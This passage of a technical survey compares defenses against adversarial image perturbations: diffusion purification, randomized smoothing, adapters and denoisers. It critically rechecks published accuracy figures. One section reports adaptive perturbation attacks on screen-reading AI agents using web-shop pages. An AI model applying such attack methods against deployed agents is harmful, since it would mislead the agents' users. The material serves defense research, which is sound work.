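The table lists evaluations of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each with DiffPure in front of a Wide-ResNet classifier. All the evaluations average over the noise.

| Study | Attack | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | BPDA | Identity | 81.4% |
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | AutoAttack | Shortened purifier | 63.6% |
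| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD | Shortened purifier | 46.8% |
| Du and colleagues, May 2026 | PGD | Exact | 41.8% |

AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD against this random defense. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with averaging for diffusion purifiers.

Each study used about 510 images, so the margins of error are around 4 points, and the last drop, from 46.8% to 41.8%, could be due to the choice of images. The shortened purifier had apparently already exposed most of the weakness that exact gradients reveal.

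On ImageNet at 4/255, Du and colleagues measured 22% robust accuracy for DiffPure with a ResNet-50, down from the 40.9% Nie and colleagues had reported. With a larger Wide-ResNet, the figure fell from 44.4% to 34%. They tested only 100 images, so the second drop is barely larger than chance would explain, though the first is clearly larger.

A purifier based on an energy model did far worse. It moves each image toward more probable images in 1,500 small random steps. Du and colleagues measured its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 49.8% with the identity approximation and 6.1% with exact gradients. If a long random process were enough to make a system robust, this purifier should have beaten DiffPure, which takes about a hundred steps.

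DiffPure held up much better against ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.5 on CIFAR-10, probably because these perturbations are smaller relative to the noise. Nie and colleagues had reported 78.6% robust accuracy, and Du and colleagues got 70.0% with one purified copy per image and 77.7% with the average of 50.

### What the noise contributes

Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with a version that adds no fresh noise in the reverse steps. Robust accuracy was 70.6% with this noise and 39.9% without it, which they took as evidence that randomness protects the classifier. But another random sampler scored only 38.5%, so randomness alone cannot explain the result.

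The advantage also shrank under better attacks. Lee and Kim compared random reverse steps with DDIM, a sampler that normally adds no noise in those steps. At about DiffPure's noise level, robust accuracy was 44.8% with random steps and 37.2% with DDIM. With twice as many forward steps, it was 50.4% with random steps and 51.3% with DDIM. Most of the original 31-point advantage probably came from the random version being harder to attack. Both samplers started from a randomly noised image, so this comparison doesn't show how they would perform with no randomness.

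Hoang and colleagues conclude that a purifier should also withstand an attacker who knows its random numbers in advance. They cite tests by Liu and colleagues in which random purifiers could lose most of their robust accuracy to such an attacker. This requirement is stricter than Kerckhoffs' principle, which allows a defense to use fresh secret numbers. Such numbers do protect the model as long as the attacker can't predict them.

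A purifier can have some robustness without any randomness. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked neural networks that compress and reconstruct an image before a classifier receives it. These compressors are deterministic, and some come in versions trained to produce more realistic images. On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-50 behind a compressor called CRDR kept 34.5% accuracy with the realistic version and 16.3% with the less realistic one, compared with 5.2% behind JPEG. Räber and colleagues suggest that realistic reconstructions stay close to the images the classifier was trained on, while the details added by the compressor obscure the perturbation. Most of their attacks ran for only ten steps, so these accuracies may be too high.

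### Purifiers for agents that read screens

In their November 2026 test on web-shop pages, Lin and colleagues attacked both diffusion purifiers and JPEG compression with the same clearly visible perturbations of up to 64/255. The table compares the oblivious attack, which they call grey-box, with the adaptive one.

| Defense | Pages | Correct, oblivious attack | Correct, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
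| **Cheap transformations** | | | |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise, 16 gray levels | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| **Diffusion purifiers** | | | |
| One fixed noise level | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC-4, extra noise in selected areas | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4+, more noise elsewhere too | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| SSNI, noise level estimated from the image | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP, noise level set by a stopping rule | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

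The low-compute transformations lost most of their apparent robustness, including the one that only adds random noise. Three of the diffusion purifiers kept at least half of their pages correct. They add much heavier noise, which the vision-language model can tolerate only because the denoiser removes most of it. SSNI and DiffCAP did worse even in the oblivious test. SSNI added too little noise because its estimate barely changed in response to the smooth, low-frequency perturbations.

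The adaptive attack used exact gradients through the diffusion purifiers, but Lin and colleagues still call the accuracies upper bounds. When they ran the attack three times as long and added a restart on 20 of the pages, accuracy fell from 95% to 80% with the fixed noise level, but by only 2.5 points with DC-4. They didn't report this check for DC-4+, which has the best result in the table.

### How much robustness survives

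DiffPure's 41.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under exact gradients is better than no defense, but adversarial training does considerably better on that dataset. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD, for a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The first three rows come from Lee and Kim, whose adversarially trained models date from 2022 or earlier.

| System | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
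|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained model | 87.5 / 66.0 | 63.9 / 39.1 |
| DiffPure, shortened-purifier gradients | 90.1 / 46.8 | 71.5 / 38.7 |
| Lee and Kim's own purifier | 90.2 / 55.8 | 70.7 / 42.2 |
| DiffPure, exact gradients (Du and colleagues) | 93.3 / 41.8 | 77 / 22 |

In Lee and Kim's ImageNet tests, DiffPure is as robust as adversarial training and has higher clean accuracy. DiffPure falls behind when the attack uses exact gradients, although that result comes from a different and much smaller set of images. Lee and Kim's own purifier, which adds noise gradually over eight rounds, seems to be more robust than adversarial training on ImageNet. Räber and colleagues object that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had defeated DiffPure and did not develop a new attack for their own design.

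The results of Wang, Zheng and colleagues also favor adversarial training at 4/255. Direct PGD attacks fooled their four adversarially trained classifiers on 14% to 42% of images, while the attack transferred from the stand-in fooled the diffusion purifiers on 58% to 91%. The transferred attack ran for more steps, but the attacker had no access to the purifiers.

More recent purifiers may have closed the gap. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) uses much more noise and corrects the image during the reverse process to keep it near the original. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 under AutoAttack, which they call a record for both purification and adversarial training. NADD takes fewer than 38 steps, so evaluators can compute its full gradient, and Nguyen and colleagues say its robustness doesn't depend on obscuring gradients. But they also conjecture that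 extra noise helps by misleading attacks that rely on estimates from the diffusion model. A stronger attack than AutoAttack could overcome that kind of protection, and AutoAttack overstated DiffPure's robustness by 17 points compared with PGD.

Purifiers may also have an advantage because they don't train on one particular type of attack. Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with a classifier trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. When the attack instead used ℓ2 perturbations of length 1, the classifier kept 19.2% accuracy and DiffPure 70.9%. When the attack slightly shifted pixels, the classifier kept 4.8% and DiffPure 55.0%. The DiffPure figures rely on adjoint gradients and are probably too high, but even if its true accuracy on these attacks were much lower, DiffPure would still be more accurate than the classifier.

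### Why better attacks don't affect a smoothing certificate

DiffPure begins by adding Gaussian noise to the input, as randomized smoothing does. If someone used it to classify many noisy copies of each image and took a majority vote, the smoothing theorem would cover the whole system, including the random reverse steps. Purifiers normally use only one or a few copies and have no certificate. Nguyen and colleagues describe denoised smoothing as using a denoiser to remove the adversarial perturbation directly. This description omits the noise and the vote that the certificate depends on.

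The certified radius depends only on σ and the votes, not on any gradient, so a better attack could lower DiffPure's 41.8% but not a certified accuracy.

This guarantee covers much smaller perturbations than the tests at 8/255. With DiffPure's noise of σ ≈ 0.17, the classifier must assign the same class to about 99.8% of the noisy copies to certify a radius of 0.5. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same class, the certified radius is only about 0.65, while a perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have a length of 1.74.

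## Certified accuracy of adapters and denoisers compared

Randomized smoothing can certify both designs in the same way, because its theorem holds for any base classifier. Each vote is f(D(x + η); W) with a denoiser and f(x + η; W, φ) with an adapter, where φ stands for the adapter's new weights. Two certified accuracies are comparable only if they are measured at the same radius on images of the same size. Two papers from 2024 compare adapters with denoisers directly, but their most striking figures probably don't meet this condition.

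### Training an adapter on noise

To prepare a frozen model for smoothing, the owner chooses φ to minimize

E[ −log F(x + η; W, φ)_y ],

where F gives the class probabilities, y is the correct label, and the average runs over training images and draws of noise. Each training step adds fresh noise to a batch of images, runs the model once and updates φ. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps runs the model eight times per batch, and its result depends on how good the training attack is.

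This is the ordinary classification loss. Deng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Adapters*, explain why it suits smoothing. The smoothed classifier needs a high average probability for the correct class, and by Jensen's inequality

log E[F(x + η)_y] ≥ E[log F(x + η)_y].

Reducing the loss therefore raises a lower bound on that average, with probabilities used in place of votes. Unlike training a denoiser on pixel error, the method requires labeled images and access to the model's weights.

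Training only a new classification head achieves little when the frozen backbone had ordinary pretraining. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Masked AutoEncoders Help Robust Classification*, tried this with a ViT-B on ImageNet and got 13.3% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. They got 45.3% with a frozen ViT-B that they had pretrained to reconstruct images from noisy, partly masked copies. As with adversarial training, a new head does much better on a backbone that can already cope with the disturbance.

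Certification also rewards near-unanimous votes, which the ordinary loss does not directly encourage. Wu and colleagues therefore add two terms when they train their whole network on noise:

λ · KL(F̄ ‖ F(x + η)) + μ · H(F̄),

where F̄ is the average prediction over many noisy copies. The first term penalizes copies whose predictions differ from the average, and the second penalizes an average that is spread over several classes. With ViT-L, a transformer of about 304 million weights, and σ = 0.5, these terms raised certified accuracy from 59.3% to 64.6% at radius 1.0 and from 45.8% to 53.7% at radius 1.5. Lei and colleagues use a similar loss. The two adapter methods below use only the ordinary loss, so adapters may be capable of better results than they report.

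### The two adapter methods

Fu and Wang (2024), in *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, start from a ViT-B that someone else has already trained for the task. They compare four ways of teaching it to recognize noisy images:

- rank-2 updates to two of the four attention matrices in each block, with about 81,000 trained weights
- bottleneck adapters
- deep prompts with 100 tokens per block
- full fine-tuning.

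Deng and colleagues call their method the certifying adapters framework, or CAF. Their adapter runs beside the frozen feature extractor and adds its output to the extractor's:

F(x + η) = head( z(x + η) + a(x + η) ).

Here z is the frozen extractor, and the adapter a and the head are both trainable. For vision transformers, the adapter is a low-rank update of rank 4. For ResNet-110, it is the convolutional part of a ResNet-18, another standard image classifier.

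An adapter trained at one noise level may be useless at another. The table shows how often CAF's ViT-B recognizes noisy ImageNet pictures.

| Training noise | Tested at σ = 0.25 | Tested at σ = 0.5 | Tested at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 75.8% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| σ = 0.5 | 55.7% | 65.5% | 0.2% |
| σ = 1.0 | 29.1% | 28.8% | 46.0% |
| One adapter, all three levels | 55.3% | 55.1% | 16.3% |
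| Three adapters combined | 73.3% | 62.8% | 41.7% |

The adapter trained at σ = 1.0 does worse at lower noise levels. A diffusion denoiser avoids this problem because it takes the noise level as an input.

In randomized smoothing, the defender adds the noise and so always knows σ. A defender who wants to offer several noise levels can store one adapter for each and load the right one, which is 2 to 4 points more accurate than combining the three adapters. Deng and colleagues recommend the combination for unknown noise levels.

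### Noise levels and radii in the same column

Fu and Wang report 61.08% certified accuracy on ImageNet for low-rank updates, compared with 71.1% for diffusion denoising. They call the two comparable in their abstract. Both figures are in a column headed σ = 0.50, but Carlini and colleagues measured the 71.1% at a *radius* of 0.5, using σ = 0.25. The other figures copied from earlier papers have the same problem.

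The 61.08% is almost certainly accuracy at radius zero with noise of σ = 0.5. Fu and Wang describe their results as accuracies "for different noise magnitudes", and report 61.1% at 0.5 and 39.0% at 1.0. These figures resemble the 65.5% and 46.0% that Deng and colleagues measured at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 with a similar update to the same kind of model. If Fu and Wang's figures were for radii of 0.5 and 1.0 instead, they would be 11 and 15 points below CAF's 71.8% and 53.6%.

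The numbers in parentheses beside these results also need explaining. For low-rank updates on ImageNet, the table gives 61.08 with a "clean accuracy" of 3.9. But a smoothed classifier's certified accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy at the same σ, because an image counts as certified only if the classifier labels it correctly. Cohen and colleagues note that certified accuracy at radius zero is the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy.

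The 3.9% must therefore measure something else, most likely the adapted model's accuracy when it classifies each clean image once, without noise or voting. The update was trained only on noisy images, at σ = 0.5, so the adapted model can easily fail on clean ones. CAF's adapter for σ = 1.0 also got worse with less noise. Poor accuracy on clean images doesn't harm the smoothed system, which adds noise to every image before classifying it. But an owner who switched off smoothing to save time would also have to remove the update, or accuracy would drop to 3.9%.

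In the rows for earlier methods, the numbers in parentheses are the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy. The next table uses them to compare accuracy on ImageNet at radius zero, with the same noise level in each column. DMAE, the method of Wu and colleagues, trains every weight.

| System | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| PEFTSmoothing, low-rank update to ViT-B | 61.1% | 39.0% |
| PEFTSmoothing, deep prompts | 38.7% | 16.0% |
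| PEFTSmoothing, bottleneck adapters | 24.1% | 11.4% |
| PEFTSmoothing, full fine-tuning | 62.4% | 34.7% |
| CAF, low-rank update to ViT-B | 65.5% | 46.0% |
| ResNet-50 trained on noise | 57% | 44% |
| DMAE, ViT-B | 73.0% | 58.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, frozen BEiT-large | 77.1% | 60.0% |

The gap between Fu and Wang's low-rank update and diffusion denoising is now 16 points at σ = 0.5 and 21 at σ = 1.0, compared with 10 and 15 in their own table. Some of the gap comes from classifier size, because BEiT-large is more than three times the size of ViT-B. Fu and Wang also plot certified accuracy against radius at matched noise levels, and describe the diffusion denoiser as only slightly ahead on ImageNet. If they used ViT-B behind the denoiser in those plots, the difference in classifiers accounts for much of the gap.

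Low-rank updates roughly match full fine-tuning in these experiments, but full fine-tuning itself scored low. Wu and colleagues got 73.0% and 58.0% from a transformer of the same size, after long pretraining on noisy images and with the additional loss terms. Fu and Wang's results therefore don't show that training 81,000 weights works as well as training 86 million. The bottleneck adapters may also have done poorly because of their training settings, since they have some 40 times as many weights as the low-rank updates.

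### Enlarged images on CIFAR-10

The claims for CIFAR-10 are far larger. Fu and Wang report between 94.6% and 98.2% for low-rank updates, against 32.1% to 76.7% for diffusion denoising. Matching the noise levels closes part of this gap:

| System | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEFTSmoothing, low-rank update to ViT-B | 98.2% | 97.4% | 94.6% |
| CAF, low-rank update to ViT-B | 98.2% | 97.9% | 96.8% |
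| Diffusion denoiser, frozen ViT-B | 88.1% | 77.0% | 50.8% |
| ResNet-110 trained on noise | 77% | 66% | 47% |

The 50.8% is measured on single noisy copies, not votes. The adapters' lead at σ = 0.25 shrinks from 21.5 points to 10, but it is still about 44 points at σ = 1.0. Mislabeled columns can't explain CAF's other results either. Deng and colleagues report that its certified accuracy falls from 97.1% at radius 0.25 to 92.8% at radius 1.0, where diffusion denoising has 32.1%.

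At σ = 1.0, the standard deviation of the noise equals the distance from black to white, so it is surprising that a classifier could still recognize 95% of 32 × 32 images. The noise was probably added after the images were enlarged. ViT-B was pretrained on 224 × 224 images, so CIFAR-10 images have to be enlarged sevenfold in each direction, which turns each original pixel into a square of 49 pixels.

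Suppose the noise comes after the enlargement. The 49 pixels start with the same value and receive independent noise, so the model can average them and reduce the noise to

σ/√49 = σ/7.

Noise of σ = 1.0 then hides no more detail than noise of σ = 0.14 would on the original image. Cohen and colleagues discuss this effect in an appendix to explain why larger images tolerate more noise.

The certified radius shrinks by the same factor. Enlarging the image repeats each pixel change 49 times, which makes the attacker's perturbation √49 = 7 times as long. A certified radius of 1.0 on the enlarged image therefore protects against changes of only about 0.14 on the original 32 × 32 image. The certificate is still valid, but it covers a much weaker attacker than a radius of 1.0 on the original would.

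Neither paper states whether the noise came before or after the enlargement, so this explanation is an inference. Three observations support it:

1. At an effective noise level of 0.14, accuracies of 95% to 97% are believable. The diffusion denoiser with a fine-tuned ViT-B reaches 91.2% at σ = 0.25, which is heavier noise.
2. On ImageNet, where the pictures don't need this enlargement, CAF's accuracy falls from 75.8% to 46.0% as σ rises from 0.25 to 1.0. On CIFAR-10 it falls by less than 2 points.
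3. Wu and colleagues also enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 224 × 224 for a ViT-B, and they trained all its weights on noise. They certified 36.1% at radius 1.0, or 37.7% with further pretraining on CIFAR-10. These results are in line with those of methods that use 32 × 32 images throughout, which suggests that they measured noise and radius at the original size.

Unless this explanation is right, a small update would have to beat full training of the same kind of transformer by 55 points. The explanation would put CAF's 92.8% at a radius of about 0.14 on the usual scale. The diffusion denoiser with a fine-tuned ViT-B reaches 91.2% at radius zero and 79.3% at radius 0.25, so CAF might still be ahead, but not by 60 points.

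Fu and Wang's CIFAR-10 ablations are also less informative if the noise was effectively this light. They found that rank-1 updates and ten-token prompts worked nearly as well as larger ones, which is unsurprising on an easy task. In CAF's test on ImageNet at σ = 0.25, ranks 3 and 4 did better than rank 5, which is stronger evidence that a small rank is enough.

### CAF's results with ResNet-110

Another set of CAF experiments on CIFAR-10 uses ResNet-110, which takes 32 × 32 images directly, so image size can't explain the results. The experiments start from models that Cohen and colleagues and others had already trained for smoothing. One of the training methods, SmoothAdv, combines adversarial training with noise. DiffSmooth denoises each noisy copy with a diffusion model, adds noise again and takes another vote.

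| System | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 trained on noise | 75.0% | 42.8% | 23.0% | 9.8% |
| The same with CAF | 84.2% | 73.2% | 62.0% | 47.6% |
| ResNet-110 trained with SmoothAdv | 73.6% | 57.2% | 37.6% | 19.4% |
| The same with CAF | 86.6% | 75.0% | 65.1% | 47.8% |
| The same with DiffSmooth | 82.8% | 62.8% | 41.2% | 22.0% |

CAF more than doubles the best competing result at radius 2.0. Certifying that radius requires σ = 1.0, since even 100,000 unanimous votes at σ = 0.5 certify only about 1.9. The model must also label at least 97.7% of an image's noisy copies correctly, which CAF supposedly does for 47.8% of the test images. At the same noise level, the model of Cohen and colleagues labels only 47% of images correctly at radius zero, and the fine-tuned system of Jang and colleagues reaches 48.1% on 1,000 images. CAF would therefore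 have to meet the 97.7% threshold on about as many images as these systems label correctly at radius zero.

That is mathematically possible, but the paper gives no convincing reason for it. Deng and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from the framework itself, because larger adapters helped very little. But even their smallest adapter, the ResNet-18 encoder, has about 11 million weights, compared with 1.7 million in the frozen ResNet-110. The adapter is a second, larger classifier, and the trainable head could learn to rely on it almost entirely. Size alone doesn't explain the results either, since an ensemble of smoothing-trained networks with 17 million weights in total certifies only 38.8% at radius 1.0.

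The comparison that Jang and colleagues published six months later covers more than a dozen smoothing methods but includes neither CAF nor PEFTSmoothing. None of the methods it covers exceeds 40% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10. Until someone independently reproduces the ResNet-110 results, they are poor evidence for adapters. Even then, they wouldn't show what a small update can do for an ordinary frozen model.

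### Noise added in the wrong place

Fu and Wang also propose a version for models available only through an API. An autoencoder computes a pattern h(x) from the image, and the system adds it to the pixels. Training estimates gradients from queries to the model, since it can't compute them directly. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, they report 83% certified accuracy, compared with 60% for a conventional denoiser. They also report better results than diffusion denoising at radii above 0.4.

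Although they call this prompt tuning, the trained part is in front of the frozen model, as a denoiser would be. The order of operations also undermines the certificate. According to their formula, the model receives

clip(x + s · h(x)) + η,

where s sets the strength of the pattern and clip keeps the pixel values valid. As with noise added after a denoiser, the certificate covers only changes to the image with the pattern already added. But the attacker changes x, which also changes h(x). Before clipping, a perturbation δ moves the image with its pattern by

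δ + s · (h(x + δ) − h(x)),

which can be much longer than δ. The reported radius therefore doesn't guarantee protection against an attack of that size on the original image. Adding the noise to x first and then computing the pattern from the noisy image would restore the guarantee, but Fu and Wang would have to measure the accuracy again.

### ImageNet results at the same radius

The fairest comparison is CAF on ImageNet, because Deng and colleagues report certified accuracy by radius there, as the earlier papers do, and the CIFAR-10 problem doesn't arise. The next table groups the systems by approximate classifier size. The second row is the rerun by Lei and colleagues.

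| System | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smaller classifiers** | | | | |
| CAF, ViT-B | 71.8% | 53.6% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
| One-shot diffusion denoising, frozen transformer | 61.0% | 41.4% | 21.2% | – |
| DMAE, ViT-B, all weights trained | 69.6% | 57.9% | 35.4% | 22.5% |
| **Larger classifiers** | | | | |
| CAF, ViT-L | 75.4% | 65.1% | 36.7% | 23.9% |
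| One-shot diffusion denoising, frozen BEiT-large | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| DiffSmooth, ViT-L | 77.2% | 63.2% | 37.6% | 24.8% |
| DMAE, ViT-L, all weights trained | 73.6% | 64.6% | 41.5% | 27.5% |

Deng and colleagues tested 500 images, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points. CAF with ViT-B is therefore level with the much larger BEiT-large system at radii 0.5 and 1.0. CAF with ViT-L is clearly ahead of one-shot denoising at radii of 1.0 and above. DiffSmooth leads CAF at radii 0.5, 2.0 and 3.0, but only within the margin of error.

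DMAE's ViT-L beats CAF at the larger radii, by 4.8 points at radius 2.0 and 3.6 at radius 3.0, so Deng and colleagues' claim that CAF beats the methods that don't use diffusion doesn't hold there. With ViT-B, DMAE leads CAF from radius 1.0 onward, but only by small margins.

CAF's advantage over denoising also depends on the frozen classifier behind the denoiser. CAF scores 11 to 13 points higher than denoising with the smaller transformer that Lei and colleagues used. But Hedayatnia and colleagues measured 54% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 for denoising with a frozen BEiT-v2 base, about the same as CAF with a ViT-B, although they tested only 100 images. None of these comparisons tests an adapter and a denoiser on exactly the same frozen classifier.

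CAF also keeps an unusually large share of its accuracy on ImageNet when its predictions are certified. At σ = 1.0, its ViT-B recognizes 46.0% of noisy images and certifies 34.2% at radius 2.0, a share of about 74%. The share is 61% for DMAE (which trains specifically for consistent votes), 49% for diffusion denoising and 43% for a noise-trained ResNet-50. Part of the difference may come from measurement, because the 46.0% covers the full test set and may count single noisy copies of images instead of votes. Still, the difference and the ResNet-110 results together are a reason to want a replication before relying on CAF's lead.

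A low-rank update can probably match the certified accuracy of one-shot diffusion denoising on ImageNet, and may beat it at radii of 1.0 and above. Later work doesn't test a low-rank update alone, because Lei et al. train a whole network, while Hedayatnia et al. and Jang et al. keep a denoiser in front of the model.

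## Loss of accuracy on clean images, and using both methods together

Both designs usually lower accuracy on clean images. Most images that reach a deployed classifier are clean, so this loss affects everyday use, while robustness helps only during an attack. Some researchers combine the designs by keeping a denoiser in front of the classifier and also training the classifier on denoised images.

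### What denoising does to a clean image

Denoised smoothing affects clean images too, because the defender adds noise to every image. With one-shot denoising, any error in the noise estimate remains in the image, multiplied by σ on the diffusion model's scale from −1 to 1. That factor is 0.5 at σ = 0.25 and 2 at σ = 1.0, so an equally inaccurate estimate leaves four times as much error at the higher noise level. Hedayatnia and colleagues call the result covariate shift, meaning that the classifier's inputs no longer resemble its training images. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found that denoised versions differed more from the clean ones as σ increased, both in ℓ2 distance and on a measure of perceived similarity.

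Better training can't remove this error completely. Hoang and colleagues note that the squared-error loss is lowest when the denoiser returns the average of all clean images that could have produced the noisy one, and an average of sharp images is blurry. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be black (−1) or white (1). The best estimate from its noisy value v is tanh(v/σ²). If the pixel is white and its noise is zero, the estimate is 0.999 at σ = 0.5 on this scale, which is nearly white, but 0.24 at σ = 2, which is closer to mid-gray. A real denoiser does better because it also uses neighboring pixels, but it still averages over any detail it can't determine.

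Denoising can also change what the picture shows. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) give the example of a photograph from which denoising removed the main object, a boat. They measured how much denoising hurts performance on four tasks by putting an ImageNet diffusion model in front of DINOv2, a frozen vision transformer whose features serve many purposes. Their light setting corresponds to about σ = 0.02 on the diffusion model's standard noise schedule, and their heavy setting to σ = 1.0. The table gives results on clean images for the largest version of DINOv2 they tested.

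| Task | No denoising | Light noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (accuracy) | 97.5% | 98.0% | 83.5% |
| Marking out objects (overlap with the correct outline) | 76.9% | 77.0% | 63.2% |
| Finding pictures of the same building (average precision) | 88.9% | 88.6% | 66.5% |
| Estimating depth (error, lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

Light noise doesn't reduce accuracy, but it can't certify a radius of even 0.1. Heavy noise raises the depth error by 57%, while classification accuracy falls by only 14%. This fits the blurring explanation, since a blurry cat is still recognizable but its exact distance from the camera is harder to judge. Classification results, which make up nearly all the evidence on denoised smoothing, may therefore understate how much a denoiser hurts performance on other tasks. Using a larger model didn't reduce the loss in classification accuracy,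 since the smallest version also lost about 14 points.

### How much of the loss training can recover

A classifier may lose accuracy on denoised images because they are unfamiliar or because they have lost information that identifies the class. Training the classifier on denoised images should fix the first problem but can't fix the second. An experiment by Carlini and colleagues on CIFAR-10 helps to separate these causes by comparing frozen classifiers with ones fine-tuned on denoised images, using the same diffusion denoiser. The table gives clean accuracy.

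| Classifier | No defense | σ = 0.25, frozen | σ = 0.25, fine-tuned | σ = 0.5, frozen | σ = 0.5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 95.2% | 83.8% | 85.9% | 65.8% | 74.5% |
| ViT-B | 97.9% | 88.1% | 91.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% |

Fine-tuning recovered between about a fifth and a third of the lost accuracy. It also raised the Wide-ResNet's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 26.1% to 36.4%. The classifier's unfamiliarity with denoised images therefore explains part of the loss, but most of the loss remains after fine-tuning.

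Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, explain why some loss is unavoidable. As σ grows, the noisy image contains less information about its class, whatever the defender does with it afterward. This also applies to an adapter that takes the noisy image directly as input. A larger σ makes larger certified radii possible but lowers clean accuracy in both designs.

When information is missing, a good denoiser should produce varied guesses, so that the votes are split and the smoothed classifier abstains. Jeong and Shin found that diffusion models sometimes produce the same wrong class almost every time instead, for example because a certain background usually goes with that class. This is worse than abstaining, because the smoothed classifier then returns the wrong label with a large certified radius, which guarantees only that the label is stable.

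### What an adapter gives up

An adapter or low-rank update applies to every image, since the model can't tell which ones are attacked. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, use a simple model from earlier work to explain why robustness can then cost clean accuracy. Let the label y be 1 or −1. One feature of the image is closely tied to the label and hard to disturb. Each of d other features equals ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small. A classifier that averages the weak features is right with probability

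Φ(η√d).

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.0233, averaging the weak features gives 99% accuracy. But an attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.0466 against the label reverses the average, and accuracy falls to 1%. If the strong feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, a classifier that uses only this feature scores 90% with or without the attack. Adversarial training pushes the model toward the strong feature, and the model loses nine points of clean accuracy because it ignores the weak features, which are useful but easy to disturb.

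The small size of an update seems to matter less than this. In the ImageNet experiments of Yuan and colleagues, low-rank updates reduced clean accuracy about as much as full adversarial training did. With SAFT, however, Wang and colleagues found clean accuracy about 2.5 points lower than with full training, probably because the frozen weights leave less room to fit clean images.

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues also measured how the tradeoff develops during ordinary fine-tuning, without adversarial training. They adapted a ViT-B to five datasets with seven methods and repeatedly tested it with a weak PGD attack of 1/255. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps with most methods. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10%. On the three harder datasets, robustness dropped most sharply over roughly the last ten points of improvement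 in clean accuracy.

The methods were compared by plotting accuracy against robustness at every checkpoint, keeping the best combinations and measuring the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means a better tradeoff.

| What they trained | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias terms only (BitFit) | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compressed adapters (Compacter) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
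| Scaling factors (IA³) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Low-rank updates | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary adapters | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Every weight | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Head only | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

BitFit, which changes only the bias terms (the constants that each layer adds), is within 0.01 of Compacter on all three harder datasets and far ahead on the other two. The table therefore gives little reason to switch methods for harder tasks, although the paper concludes that bias terms work best on simple tasks and Compacter on complex ones. Low-rank updates beat full fine-tuning on four of the five datasets, and ordinary adapters do about as well as full fine-tuning.

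The study used ordinary training, which left robustness low in every case. The results suggest that the choice of which weights to train affects the tradeoff, but the ranking could be different under adversarial training, which the study didn't test.

### Training the classifier on the worst noise

The first way to combine the designs is to keep the diffusion denoiser and train the classifier behind it. Carlini and colleagues did this with random noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues argue that random draws rarely produce the denoiser's worst mistakes, and train on noise chosen to cause them:

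min over φ of E[ max over ε of −log F_φ(x̂(ε))_y ],

where φ now stands for the classifier's weights and x̂(ε) is the image after adding noise ε and denoising. The exact maximum is out of reach, so each training step approximates it:

1. Draw random noise, add it to the image, denoise the result and classify it.
2. Trace the gradient of the loss back through the classifier and the denoiser to the noise.
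3. Move every noise value a small distance in the direction that raises the loss (0.1 standard deviations on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet).
4. Add the altered noise to the original image, denoise again and update the classifier on the result.

A shift of 0.1 is tiny compared with the noise, but over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the shifts add up to about 5.5 standard deviations in the harmful direction. That is much farther than random noise normally goes in that direction, so training uses harder images than the classifier will encounter in use.

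The table shows the results for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10.

| Noise | Training on denoised images | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | None (frozen) | 78.4% | 45.2% | – |
| σ = 0.25 | Random noise | 79.0% | 57.0% | – |
| σ = 0.25 | Worst-case noise | 76.4% | 59.8% | – |
| σ = 0.5 | None (frozen) | 62.0% | 39.8% | 23.0% |
| σ = 0.5 | Random noise | 72.8% | 55.8% | 42.8% |
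| σ = 0.5 | Worst-case noise | 75.2% | 62.8% | 46.6% |
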